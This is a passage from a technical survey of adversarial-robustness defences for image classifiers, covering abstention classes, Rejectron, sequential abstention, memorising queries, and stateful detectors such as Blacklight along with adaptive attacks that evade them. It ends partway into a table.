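Balcan and colleagues proved that every classifier that never refuses to answer is vulnerable to this attacker, who succeeds with a probability of nearly one half on almost all inputs from at least one class. The proof uses a ball in feature space so large that nearly all ordinary inputs lie close to its centre. The classifier assigns every point in the ball to a class, so at least one class fills no more than half of it. Moving a suitable distance in a random direction from an input of that class leads to a random point in the ball, which has about an even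 chance of belonging to another class.

A classifier that can refuse does not have to assign a class to all that empty space. Balcan and colleagues' version finds the nearest training example, returns its class if it is within a distance τ, and refuses otherwise. The attacker now has to hit a small target around a training example of another class. With m training examples, n features and a distance r to the nearest example of another class, the chance that the random line passes through such a target is at most about

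m · (cτ/r)^(n − 1)

where c is a constant. With 50,000 examples, 128 features and cτ/r equal to one half, this is below 10⁻³³.

The guarantee requires well-separated classes, and a small τ makes the classifier refuse ordinary inputs that are far from every training example. The guarantee is also weaker against an attacker who can choose the starting input, because they can pick one with a small r. If an ordinary input already lies within τ of an example of the wrong class, the classifier gets it wrong without any attack, and an attacker can submit that input repeatedly.

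These results are consistent with Tramèr's theorem, in which the classifier searches in the same directions the attacker can use. If a classifier were given the line the attacker was using, it could search along it, find the original input and return the right class. But the line is not set until after the developer has built the classifier. A search in every direction at any distance would find accepted inputs of every class, so it could not identify the right one.

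*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) makes the opposite assumption about the network, that a small change to the image cannot move the features far. If an adversarial example is made by changing a training image by no more than a stated amount, the classifier refuses it with probability at least 1 − τ, where τ is now a probability set in advance. This guarantee covers only small changes, whereas Balcan and colleagues' guarantee covers changes of any size but relies on the attacker's direction being random.

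### Refusing after seeing the inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let the attacker submit any inputs, even ones that don't resemble ordinary inputs. A fixed refusal rule cannot cope with this, so their method uses the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs to choose which to refuse.

The method, called Rejectron, assumes two possible answers and a known collection C of candidate rules that contains the true one. It picks a rule h from C that fits all the training examples. The attacker sees h and everything else, and can replace any number of test inputs. Rejectron then looks for another rule in C that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs still accepted. It refuses every input on which the two rules disagree, and repeats the search until no such rule remains.

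When Rejectron stops, h is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs that it answers. If h were wrong on more, the true rule would disagree with it often enough for the search to continue. Rejectron also never refuses a training example, and it refuses few unaltered test inputs because they come from the same source as the training examples.

Suppose an attacker finds one input that h gets wrong and sends it 1,000 times in a batch of 10,000. The true rule then disagrees with h on at least 10% of the batch, so Rejectron has to refuse that input if ε is below 10%. An input that h gets wrong may get through if the attacker sends it only once, but it then produces only one wrong answer.

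The size of the guarantee depends on the VC dimension d of C. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules in C can label in every possible way, and it is 2 for intervals on a line. With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of wrong answers and the share of unaltered inputs refused are both, with high probability, at most about

√(2d · log₂(2n) / n)

For d = 100 and a million examples, this is about 6%. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can do much better on these two measures for every collection of rules.

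The assumptions are demanding. If the best rule in C is wrong on a share η of inputs, the combined rate of errors and refusals cannot in general fall below the order of √η, or about 10% for η = 1%. Modern image networks have millions of weights and a correspondingly large VC dimension, so with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The defender also has to wait for a batch of inputs, which might be acceptable for a daily review of uploaded images but not for a door lock that must respond immediately.

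Tramèr's theorem does not rule out such a guarantee, because it concerns detectors guaranteed to either answer correctly or refuse at every point within a given distance of each ordinary input. Rejectron instead limits the number of mistakes on the inputs that actually arrive, and adjusts its refusals to those inputs.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a fixed price α on each refusal instead of limiting errors and refusals separately. Their method chooses refusals to minimise the worst loss that any rule consistent with the training data could cause. With high probability, the average loss is at most

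α · (share of test inputs altered) + about 2d · log₂(2n) / n

The first term is the loss a defender would incur if they knew which inputs the attacker had altered and refused exactly those. The second is about 0.4% in the earlier example, much less than 6%. Kalai and Kanade point out that their algorithms are not robust to small perturbations in the usual sense, but may refuse the altered inputs instead of misclassifying them.

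### Refusing one input at a time

In 2024, Goel and colleagues adapted this approach to inputs that arrive one at a time. In each of T rounds, the classifier receives either an ordinary input or one that the attacker has inserted, and cannot tell which. It answers or refuses, and then learns the correct class. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but a refusal counts as one only if the input was ordinary.

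Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found nearly the best possible guarantees for this setting. Their first method assumes that the defender knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. It tracks all the rules consistent with the classes revealed so far and scores how much uncertainty they leave. For each new input, it calculates what the score would be after either answer. It refuses if both scores would remain high, and otherwise gives the answer with the higher score.

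A wrong answer therefore leaves the classifier with the lower score and reduces its uncertainty by at least a quarter. The score starts below (1 + β)^d and never drops below 1, so

number of mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

where the defender chooses β. The expected number of ordinary inputs refused is at most 2T/β. With d = 10, a million rounds and β = T, the classifier makes at most 480 mistakes and refuses two ordinary inputs on average, whatever the attacker inserts.

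The task is harder when the classifier doesn't know the distribution of ordinary inputs. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that, in that case, mistakes and refusals on ordinary inputs must total at least on the order of √T over T rounds in the worst case, even for a collection of rules with d = 1. In their example, the stream has about √T blocks of inputs, only one of which is ordinary, and nothing in the data reveals which. Each refusal has about a 1 in √T chance of falling on an ordinary input, and each answer has a similar chance of being wrong, so the expected total over T rounds is about √T whatever the classifier does.

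Blanchard and colleagues showed how to reach this limit when the attacker must choose the inserted inputs in advance. Up to constant factors, the defender can have T^a mistakes and d · T^(1−a) ordinary refusals for any a from 0 up to 1. Making the two equal gives about √(dT) of each, or roughly 3,200 in a million for d = 10. The guarantees are much weaker if the attacker can adapt to the classifier's answers. For linear classifiers with p input values, the bound on ordinary refusals includes a factor of p⁵, which is about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image.

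These methods work because the classifier keeps changing. Once it has learned the correct class of an input, the attacker cannot use that input to fool it again. But someone or something must supply the correct class after every answer. A face-recognition lock gets no such correction, unlike Blanchard and colleagues' example of a computer processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next and soon gets feedback on whether it was right.

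### When the attacker wants a refusal

If a classifier is not penalised for refusing altered inputs, its developers have no reason to stop it from refusing inputs with tiny changes. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found this problem in an earlier defence called CCAT. On MNIST, CCAT refused only 1.82% of ordinary images and scored 75.5% on Tramèr's measure for changes of up to 0.4, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. But for 99.3% of the test images, a change of at most 0.02 was enough to make it refuse. If a car's sign reader behaved like this, an attacker could use tiny changes to make it refuse to read almost any sign.

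Chen and colleagues therefore penalise refusals of small changes more heavily than refusals of large ones. They pick α between 0 and 1, and count an input as a failure if a change of up to ε causes a wrong answer or a change of up to αε causes a refusal. Setting α = 0 gives Tramèr's measure, and setting α = 1 makes every refusal a failure.

For two classes, they proved what refusing near the boundary can achieve. If a classifier refuses everything within δε of the boundary, its failure rate is at most that of the original classifier, without refusals, under changes of up to

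ε′ = max( (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε )

With α = 0 and δ = 1/2, ε′ is ε/2, the same factor of two as in Tramèr's theorem. With α = 1, ε′ is larger than ε, so the guarantee is worse than for a classifier that never refuses. Chen and colleagues also showed that for some data and original classifiers, no refusal rule can improve on this bound.

Chen and colleagues' defence attacks each incoming image with ten small gradient steps and refuses it if the answer changes. On CIFAR-10, they set the size of this test change to about 1.4/255, so that the classifier refused about 5% of the ordinary images it would have got right. They then attacked the classifier with changes of up to 8/255. When refusals carried no penalty, it scored 56.7%, compared with 50.0% for the same kind of adversarially trained network with a confidence rule for refusing. When refusals carried a penalty that shrank gradually as the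 attacker's change grew, the scores were 55.7% and 49.3%.

The evaluation also included attacks designed to cause refusals instead of wrong answers. When every refusal counted as a failure, the score on CIFAR-10 fell to 44.4% or less. On MNIST, the score fell from 96.1% to 12.3% for the version with standard adversarial training, and from 95.8% to 0.4% for another version. The defence almost never accepted a wrong answer on MNIST, but an attacker could make it refuse nearly any digit.

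Some of the other CIFAR-10 results do not apply to an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file, which stores only whole brightness steps. CCAT's score fell from 27.7% to zero when refusals counted against it for changes of up to 5% of the limit, but 5% of 8/255 is less than half a step. The MNIST example is more realistic, since 0.02 is about five steps.

If the classifier's rule for refusing is fixed, attackers can cause refusals only for inputs they can alter, such as a road sign within reach. If the rule depends on earlier inputs or on the rest of a batch, one user's inputs could also make the classifier refuse another's. Goldwasser et al. and Blanchard et al. guard against this by limiting how many ordinary inputs the classifier refuses, whatever the attacker sends. They do not limit refusals of the attacker's own inputs.

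## Does adding more abstention classes bring failures close to zero?

Adding more abstention classes can in theory bring failures close to zero, but only for a classifier that picks its answers at random and abstains on almost every query. In trained networks the gains have been small, and the largest reported gain disappeared under a better attack.

### A floor of 1/(a + 2)

The case for adding classes extends the one-half floor on random answers. Suppose a stochastic classifier has k real classes and a abstention classes, and that on some input x a wrong class j is the most probable output. The true class y and each abstention class then have a probability of at most p_j. Let E be the total probability of all wrong answers, which is at least p_j. Since all the probabilities add up to 1,

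1 ≤ p_j + a · p_j + E ≤ (a + 2)E, and therefore E ≥ 1/(a + 2)

With no abstention classes this is the familiar 1/2. With eight it is 10%, and with 98 it is 1%.

Goodfellow considers classifiers that sometimes sample an "abstain" answer, but he does not give a separate minimum failure rate for them. He argues that abstaining changes the analysis very little because it makes mistakes rarer without eliminating them.

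The formula gives the lowest possible error, which may be far below the actual error. A classifier reaches this minimum only if the true class, one wrong class and all the abstention classes have equal probability, and the other wrong classes have none. If the network assigns 95% probability to a wrong class, the error on that input is at least 95%, whether the remaining 5% goes to one abstention class or is split among 98. The formula also assumes that the classifier draws its answer at random from these probabilities. Most networks instead return the most probable class, so if a wrong class has 1.1% probability and every other class has 1%, the network gives the wrong answer every time.

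### One abstention class can do the work of 98

The table shows what a classifier does with such an input when it reaches the floor.

| Abstention classes | Wrong | Right | Refused | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| 98 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 50% |

Adding abstention classes makes right and wrong answers rarer at the same rate. The true class is still no more probable than the leading wrong class, so when the classifier does answer, it is wrong at least half the time, and the last column can never fall below 50%.

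A classifier with a single abstention class of probability a/(a + 2) would behave identically, since users and attackers see the same refusal whichever class produced it. Yet the counting argument gives the two classifiers different minimum failure rates. For a = 98, merging the abstention classes leaves one output with a probability of 98%, so the wrong class is no longer the most probable output and the argument doesn't apply. Failures fall because the classifier refuses more often, and a developer could get the same reduction without any new classes by refusing 98% of queries at random.

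Random refusals would reject ordinary users' inputs as often as adversarial ones. A useful classifier has to refuse mainly the inputs it would otherwise get wrong, and the number of abstention classes does not show whether it can recognise them.

Even at the floor, an error rate of 1% per query is low enough only for some uses. It would suit a spam filter that treats refused messages as spam, because 99% of the spammer's copies would fail. A door lock is different. If each try succeeds with a probability of 1%, an intruder has an even chance after 69 tries, and 100 tries succeed with a probability of

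1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

### If every output is equally likely

A second count starts from a classifier that an attack has confused completely, so that it picks each of its k + a outputs with equal probability. Of these outputs, k − 1 are wrong classes, so the error is

(k − 1)/(k + a)

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the error is 90% with no abstention classes, 50% with eight and 8.3% with 98. Reducing it to 1% takes 890 abstention classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the error is still 91% with 98 abstention classes, and reducing it to 1% takes 98,900.

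The two counts agree when there are two real classes. With more than two, the second gives a higher error, because the first is calculated for the defender's best case, in which all the probability of error falls on a single wrong class. If the target of a targeted attack is the most probable output, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1/(k + a), where k is the number of real classes and a is the number of abstention classes. On CIFAR-10 with 98 abstention classes, this minimum is 0.9%.

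As before, right answers become rarer too. A completely confused CIFAR-10 classifier chooses each class, including the right one, with probability 1/(10 + a), where a is the number of abstention classes. When it doesn't abstain, it is therefore wrong nine times in ten, whatever the value of a.

Both counts give an abstention class as much probability as a real class, but in a trained network that probability depends on which images the developers used to teach the abstention class.

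### Classes for images that belong nowhere

An ordinary network assigns every image to one of its classes, even if the image shows nothing. Researchers have long tried adding a separate class for such images. In 2015, Nguyen and colleagues retrained a handwritten-digit network with an extra class for "fooling images", patterns that people cannot recognise but that a network labels with high confidence. They could still produce new fooling images for the retrained network.

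Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, illustrated the use of a null class with three-pixel images, so that all possible images fit inside a cube. The two classes were ramps of increasing ("up") or decreasing ("down") brightness. An ordinary network divided the entire cube between them, and parts of the "up" region lay close to genuine "down" images. When half of the training images were random noise labelled "null", the two regions shrank tightly around the genuine ramps.

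Roos then trained networks with a null class on MNIST. The null images were noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed at about 99%, and the best networks classified nearly all adversarial examples as null. But the main test used adversarial examples made with a single gradient step against a network without null training. When Carlini and Wagner directly attacked a network with a similar extra class, the class made the attack only slightly harder.

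Covering the empty space with examples is also far harder for digit images than for three-pixel images. There are more than 10^1888 possible MNIST-sized images, and each of Roos's networks was trained on about 600,000 null images.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, explain why the empty space matters. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to the edge of any large region. If a region covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, then by their formula all but about one point in seven million lies inside it or within a distance of 0.1. If a classifier must label every point, at least one class covers no more than half of the sphere, so the others together cover at least half. Almost all images of that class are then either misclassified or a short step away from another class, unless they are packed very densely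 into a small area.

Shafahi and colleagues note that a "don't know" class could help a classifier avoid adversarial examples, because the real classes could then occupy very small regions, with refusals filling the space between them. But attackers could still push images into the "don't know" region and make the classifier less useful.

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem still applies if "don't know" counts as one more class. If a class's images are widely spread, a small change can move almost any correctly classified image out of that class, although the classifier may then refuse to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. The defender also can't shrink the region assigned to such a class very far without refusing many of its ordinary images. Adding a "don't know" class works best when each class's images are tightly packed, as in MNIST. Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with MNIST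 images enlarged to have about as many input values, and found CIFAR-10 much easier to attack. They attribute this to the greater variety of its images.

The geometry an attacker faces depends on the size and shape of the refused region, so splitting the same region among ten abstention classes makes no difference to the attacker.

### Several abstention classes in certified training

Extra classes can still help a network form a better refusal region. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) give a one-dimensional example in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. Genuine inputs cluster around 0, while adversarial ones cluster around −10 and 10 and make up two thirds of all inputs. With one abstention class, a network without hidden layers can refuse everything above some threshold or everything below it, but not both ends.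 Its error is about 34%, no better than refusing every input. With two abstention classes, it can refuse both ends. Baharlouei and colleagues put the error at less than 10%, and their formula gives about 0.45% with thresholds at −5 and 5.

The second abstention class helps here because the network is too simple to draw the right region with one. A network with a hidden layer could abstain at both ends using a single abstention class. More generally, Baharlouei and colleagues point out that any network with several abstention classes is equivalent to one with a single abstention class and an extra layer that takes the highest abstention score.

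The two versions behave identically, but the one with the extra layer is harder to certify. For each wrong class j, a certificate must show that under every permitted change, either the true class or some abstention class scores at least as high as j. Interval bound propagation, a fast way to do this, calculates lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, one layer at a time. These bounds get looser with every layer. In a small demonstration with 400 points, the method failed on 13 for a two-layer network with two abstention classes and on 21 for a three-layer network with one.

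To handle several abstention classes at once, the method looks for a weighted average of the true class's score and the abstention scores that always stays above class j's score. If the average is higher than j's score, at least one of the scores in it must be higher too. More abstention classes give the method more scores to combine.

But adding classes helps only up to a point. In tests with a shallow network on CIFAR-10, performance improved as the number of abstention classes rose from one to four, then declined, and with ten the network did worse than with one. Several of the classes had ended up catching the same adversarial examples. The one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. If both abstention classes start out covering inputs above 5, a small adjustment to either one brings no improvement, so training never moves one of them to the other end.

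Baharlouei and colleagues prevent the collapse by adding a penalty during training whenever an abstention class's average weight in the certificates falls below a threshold. With this penalty, performance stayed about the same from four abstention classes up to 20, even though the floor of 1/(a + 2) falls from 17% to less than 5% over that range.

The results below are for deeper networks on CIFAR-10. An image counts towards the certified error if the method cannot prove that the network will either classify it correctly or abstain under every change of up to 8/255.

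| Network | Error on ordinary images | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention class | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| One abstention class | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| Several abstention classes | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| Several, with a tighter but slower certificate | 56.72% | 57.55% |

The first abstention class lowered the certified error by 4.8 percentage points, and the others together lowered it by another 2.2. Each step also raised the error on ordinary images. The larger improvement in the last row comes from applying a better method of proof to the same network, and the table has no matching figure for one abstention class.

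The 57.55% is also hard to reconcile with a gradient attack of the same size, which Baharlouei and colleagues report succeeded on 60.29% of images against their network. The network's error on ordinary images was 56.44% in that test. No attack can succeed more often than a valid certificate allows, so the 57.55% and 60.29% must come from different networks or different ways of scoring. The 61.45% is consistent with the attack result.

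At 16/255, the network with several abstention classes had a certified error of 64.57% but an error of 66.25% on unaltered images. The certified error is lower only because a refusal counts as a success on an attacked image but as an error on an unaltered one. Tramèr's measure counts refusals of unaltered images as failures, so the failure rate on that measure would be at least 66.25%.

### Dummy classes that are not refusals

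A much larger gain seemed to come from DUCAT, a defence that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) presented in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*. It doubles the number of outputs by giving each real class a "dummy" partner. Unlike an abstention class, a dummy class never makes the classifier refuse to answer. If the network chooses the dummy partner of "cat", the classifier answers "cat".

Wang and colleagues got the idea from attacking four networks trained with ordinary adversarial training. Up to 40% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 fooled all four. They concluded that requiring a network to put an image and its altered version in the same class may be too demanding. DUCAT instead trains the network to put altered cats mainly in the dummy class and unaltered cats mainly in the real one. For an unaltered image, the training target is 75% for the real class and 25% for the matching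 dummy class.

On CIFAR-10, adding more abstention classes seemed to avoid the usual trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 82.92% to 88.81%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 8/255 rose from 46.74% to 58.61%.

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the whole network but not which dummy class belongs to which real class, because the classifier translates the answer in a separate step. But an attacker who can see all 20 outputs could probably work out the pairs from one labelled photograph per class, because the network is trained to rank the matching dummy class second for an unaltered image.

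Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, showed how much depended on this. Standard attacks try to push the score of the true class below the highest score of any other class. Against DUCAT, the easiest way to do this is to raise the score of the true class's partner, and the classifier then translates the result back into the right answer. A real success requires some other output to beat both members of the pair:

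max(z_y, z_y′) − max over all other outputs i of z_i < 0

where z is an output's score and y′ is the partner of y. Yu and colleagues' attack lowers z_y and z_y′ together. It puts more weight on whichever is higher at that moment, and shifts the weight smoothly as the gap between them changes.

The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for standard adversarial training and two refinements of it, MART and Consistency-AT.

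| Training method | No dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, AutoAttack | Dummy classes, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.74% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

In every row, the network with dummy classes is less robust than the one without them. The same is true on CIFAR-100, where standard training scored 25.02% without dummy classes and 10.55% with them under the new attack. The comparison slightly favours the networks without dummy classes because they were tested only with AutoAttack, but these networks have no partner class that could mislead AutoAttack.

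The attack also needed little computation. A 100-step version reduced the 58.61% to 32.01%, and after three steps it was doing better than AutoAttack did after 4,900.

DUCAT does classify unaltered images more accurately, which makes the test set attack slightly harder. An attacker who sends ordinary photographs needs about nine tries to find a first mistake, instead of six. DUCAT therefore traded robustness for accuracy, and the standard attack did not reveal the loss of robustness.

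### Why searching beats counting

An attacker can treat real abstention classes in the same way as DUCAT's partners. The attacker needs one wrong class to score higher than the true class and all a abstention classes, so each new class adds one more score to beat. How much harder this makes the attack follows from the way a network turns scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose one wrong class leads the true class and every abstention class by m, and the other wrong classes have negligible scores. If the classifier draws its answer at random, its error is

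E = 1 / (1 + (a + 1) · e^(−m))

With a lead of zero, the error rate is at its floor of 1/(a + 2), where a is the number of abstention classes. With 98 abstention classes, a lead of 4.6 raises the error rate from 1% to 50%, and a lead of 9.2 raises it to 99%. If the developer adds another 9,900 abstention classes, the attacker needs a lead of 9.2 instead of 4.6 to reach 50%, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of classes. If the classifier returns its highest-scoring output instead of drawing at random, any lead above zero is enough to cause an error.

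Training could make each abstention class harder to beat by raising its score around likely adversarial examples. That would be a real defence, but its strength would come from the training. The same was true of the certified networks, where adding classes beyond about four brought no further benefit.

Another problem with the count is that it gives the chance that a randomly chosen output is wrong, whereas an attacker can search the epsilon-ball and needs only one wrong answer. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) estimated how many places there are to look. Fort searched for a single pattern that could be added to many different images and change each one to a different chosen class. Against a standard ImageNet network, the search succeeded on every image in batches of up to about 160.

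Fort's estimate assumes that each image has N regions around it in which the network is confident of some class, and that a random change lands in the desired one of C classes with probability 1/C. One change then suits n images at once with probability (1/C)^n, so such a change should exist if

N · (1/C)^n ≥ 1, or N ≥ C^n

For 1,000 classes and 100 images, N is at least 10^300. This is a rough figure for undefended networks. The changes were larger than the usual 8/255, and the model treats all classes as equally likely, as in the second count. The number of regions also depends on the network, since averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the number of images Fort could attack at once.

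Even so, the estimate shows why making wrong outputs a small share of the total offers little protection. If the network abstained in all but one in a million of those regions, 10^294 would remain. An attacker with a copy of the network can follow the gradient towards one of them without sending any queries, then submit only the finished image.

Tramèr's reduction is another reason to doubt that adding more classes could be enough. It converts any classifier that can abstain, however many abstention classes it has, into one that never abstains and is equally robust at half the distance. Near-zero failures at 8/255 would therefore imply a nearly perfect classifier at 4/255, though perhaps a very slow one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a network with standard adversarial training classified 63.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 4/255.

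## What is gained by memorising inputs?

A classifier that stores the queries it has received can stop an attacker from exploiting the same mistake twice, but it doesn't make mistakes rarer. An attacker with many different mistakes to exploit still gets past it. "Memorisation" can also mean storing the training examples and answering by looking up the closest one. This protects the stored images very well but new images much less.

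### Refusing every repeat

Goodfellow's memorisation defence stores every input and refuses any that arrives again. Under the test set attack, the classifier now gets each new input wrong with probability r and never answers a repeat. If the attacker spends a share s of the queries on new inputs, the error rate under repetition is

r̃ = s · r ≤ r

For the CIFAR-10 classifier with r = 0.02, an attacker with 10,000 queries gets at most 200 wrong answers on average, instead of 9,951.

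Memorising inputs helps a spam filter but does nothing against an attacker who needs only one success and can try different images. If each try succeeds with probability r = 0.02, the attacker has an about even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 tries.

Memorising inputs also stops an attacker from resubmitting an image until a stochastic classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier has a 1% chance of error each time it classifies an image, an attacker who submits the same image 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. If the classifier refuses repeats, the attacker gets only one try with that image, and the chance stays at 1%.

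### Answering repeats at random

Goodfellow suggests that a classifier that has to answer every query could reply to a repeated query with one of the k classes, chosen uniformly at random. A targeted attack, which seeks one particular class, then succeeds with probability 1/k, while an attacker who wants any wrong answer gets one with probability (k − 1)/k. Goodfellow's article calls 1/k the error rate, but the passage is about targeted attacks, and 1/k is their success rate.

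The table gives the long-run share of queries on which an attacker succeeds, for ten classes and r = 0.02. The row for the fixed stochastic classifier shows the lowest possible success rates once the attacker has found an input whose most probable answer is the one they want.

| Classifier | Any wrong answer | One chosen wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, deterministic | close to 100% | close to 100% |
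| Fixed, stochastic, at its floor | 50% | 10% |
| Refuses repeats | at most 2% | at most about 0.2% |
| Answers repeats at random | 90% | 10% |

Random replies are therefore a reasonable defence against targeted attacks but a poor one against untargeted attacks. They can make untargeted attacks easier, because the attacker no longer has to find a mistake and can submit any photograph repeatedly. The classifier gets each copy after the first wrong nine times in ten. With ten queries, an attacker gets wrong answers to 81% of them on average, compared with 10% against the same classifier without a memory.

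Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, make the same point about detectors that give random replies. Sending an image twice can produce a "free" adversarial example without altering the image. Honest users who send a photograph twice also get random replies.

### Near-copies, honest repeats and prepared mistakes

An attacker can easily avoid an exact match by raising or lowering one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one step, which gives up to 6,144 copies that look the same as the original but count as new. Goodfellow expects defenders to respond by refusing approximate matches as well, and presents the exact-match version only as proof that a changing classifier can beat every fixed one.

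Honest users also repeat inputs. In Goodfellow's example, a sender writes one legitimate e-mail to two people, and each recipient's mail program submits it to the classifier for a spam check. The classifier abstains on the second request. This problem rarely shows up in benchmarks because they contain almost no duplicates.

A white-box attacker can defeat the defence completely by searching for mistakes on their own copy of the classifier, collecting m different ones, and sending each once. All m answers are wrong, so r̃ is 100%. At r = 0.02, the attacker would have to screen about 500,000 labelled photographs to collect 10,000 natural mistakes, and far fewer if they also altered the photographs.

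The memory fails here because the underlying network never changes, so it repeats any mistake that has already been found. Goodfellow hopes for a later defence that changes so unpredictably that an attacker's copy of it soon goes out of date.

### Detectors that compare queries

Black-box attackers usually build an adversarial example by sending the model thousands of slightly different versions of one image and observing how its outputs change. A detector that compares each query with stored ones is meant to interrupt this search, whereas Goodfellow's defence acts only once the attacker reuses an input that has already fooled the model.

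*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first such detector. A neural network turns each image into 256 numbers, with similar-looking images close together. The detector measures the average distance from a new query to the 50 nearest queries from the same account. If this distance is too small, it reports an attack and the service closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if they arrived in random order.

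The two attacks tested had to produce a chosen wrong answer with changes of up to 5% of the pixel range. Both always succeeded eventually. One took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. An attacker would have needed a new account after every detection.

Both results come to one detection per 51 queries, which is about as often as the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and clears its memory after each alarm. An attacker can therefore make about 50 queries from each new account before being detected. Feng and colleagues later ran more efficient attacks against this detector, some with an easier goal, and succeeded in 98 to 100% of cases using 2 to 21 accounts.

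Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, dealt with this weakness by comparing each query with those of all users. Their detector, also called Blacklight, works in three steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50, so that small changes usually disappear.
2. It takes every run of 20 consecutive values (50 for larger images), turns each run into a scrambled code called a hash, and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. A secret number mixed into the hashes keeps attackers from predicting them.
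3. It refuses the query if more than 25 of its hashes match those of any one stored image.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images triggered a false alarm. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight caught between 69% and 99.6% of attack queries, depending on the attack. The 2019 detector raised one alarm per 51 queries, so it caught under 2% of them, and attackers who continued under new accounts succeeded against it in 78 to 100% of cases.

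A detector of this kind can only find attacks that send a series of similar queries. When Li and colleagues simulated attacks that needed just ten queries, Blacklight's detection rate dropped to 31% for one of them and 48% for another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who prepares an adversarial example on another network sends no such series. The detector would also miss the search phase of the test set attack, because it uses unrelated photographs. It would notice the attack only when the attacker began to resubmit a misclassified photograph.

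### Attacks that adapt to the detector

The attacks in these early tests mostly ignored the detector or disguised their queries in simple ways. But an attacker can learn something from each refusal about the boundary between queries the detector accepts and those it refuses. Feng and colleagues built attacks that use this information and tested them on Blacklight and three other detectors.

On CIFAR-10, six standard attacks had a success rate of 0% against Blacklight, but their adapted versions had success rates of 81 to 99%. On ImageNet, the adapted versions had success rates of 38 to 100%. For every combination of dataset and query-refusing detector, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

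Blacklight slowed the attacks, but the extra queries would cost an attacker little. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 900 queries without a detector and 1,540 with Blacklight. At the prices of commercial image-recognition services, the difference would cost less than a dollar. The largest extra cost that Feng and colleagues found was about $18.

Attacks still succeeded 63 to 95% of the time against Blacklight combined with a similar detector called PIHA. Feng and colleagues also made Blacklight stricter by counting about 15 shared hashes as a match instead of 25. This reduced successful attacks only modestly, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The share of ordinary images refused rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, which is 7,000 more refusals a day for a service with a million honest daily queries.

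### Catching attackers or sparing users

Changing the threshold can't remove this trade-off, as Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, showed with a simple model. The detector rounds each of an input's d values to the nearest whole number and flags a query if all of them match a stored one. Honest inputs cluster around different whole-number points, and the attacker adds normal noise with standard deviation β to every value. If the detector flags a share F of honest queries, the share D of attack queries that it catches is at most

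D ≤ 1 − [1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d] · (1 − F)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Hooda and colleagues print a much weaker limit. The last step of their proof uses the chance that every value crosses a rounding boundary, when the argument needs the chance that at least one does. The formula above makes that correction.

With 3,072 values and F = 0.1%, the detector can catch up to 99.8% of attack queries if β is 0.1, but at most 7% if β is 0.15. To catch half of the attack queries at β = 0.15, it would have to flag at least 46% of honest queries.

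Noise also makes the attack harder, because answers to noisier queries are a poorer guide to which change to make next. In tests with Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million real images, Hooda and colleagues confirmed that catching more attack queries always meant flagging more honest ones, and that larger noise made the attacker's estimates worse. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that attackers can usually find a level of noise large enough to escape detection and small enough to be useful.

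The false alarm rates above come from collections of unrelated photographs, which are easy for a detector, but a security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on 100 attack sequences and 100 honest sequences of camera stills, each 50 images long.

| | Attacks caught | Honest camera sequences flagged |
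|---|---|---|
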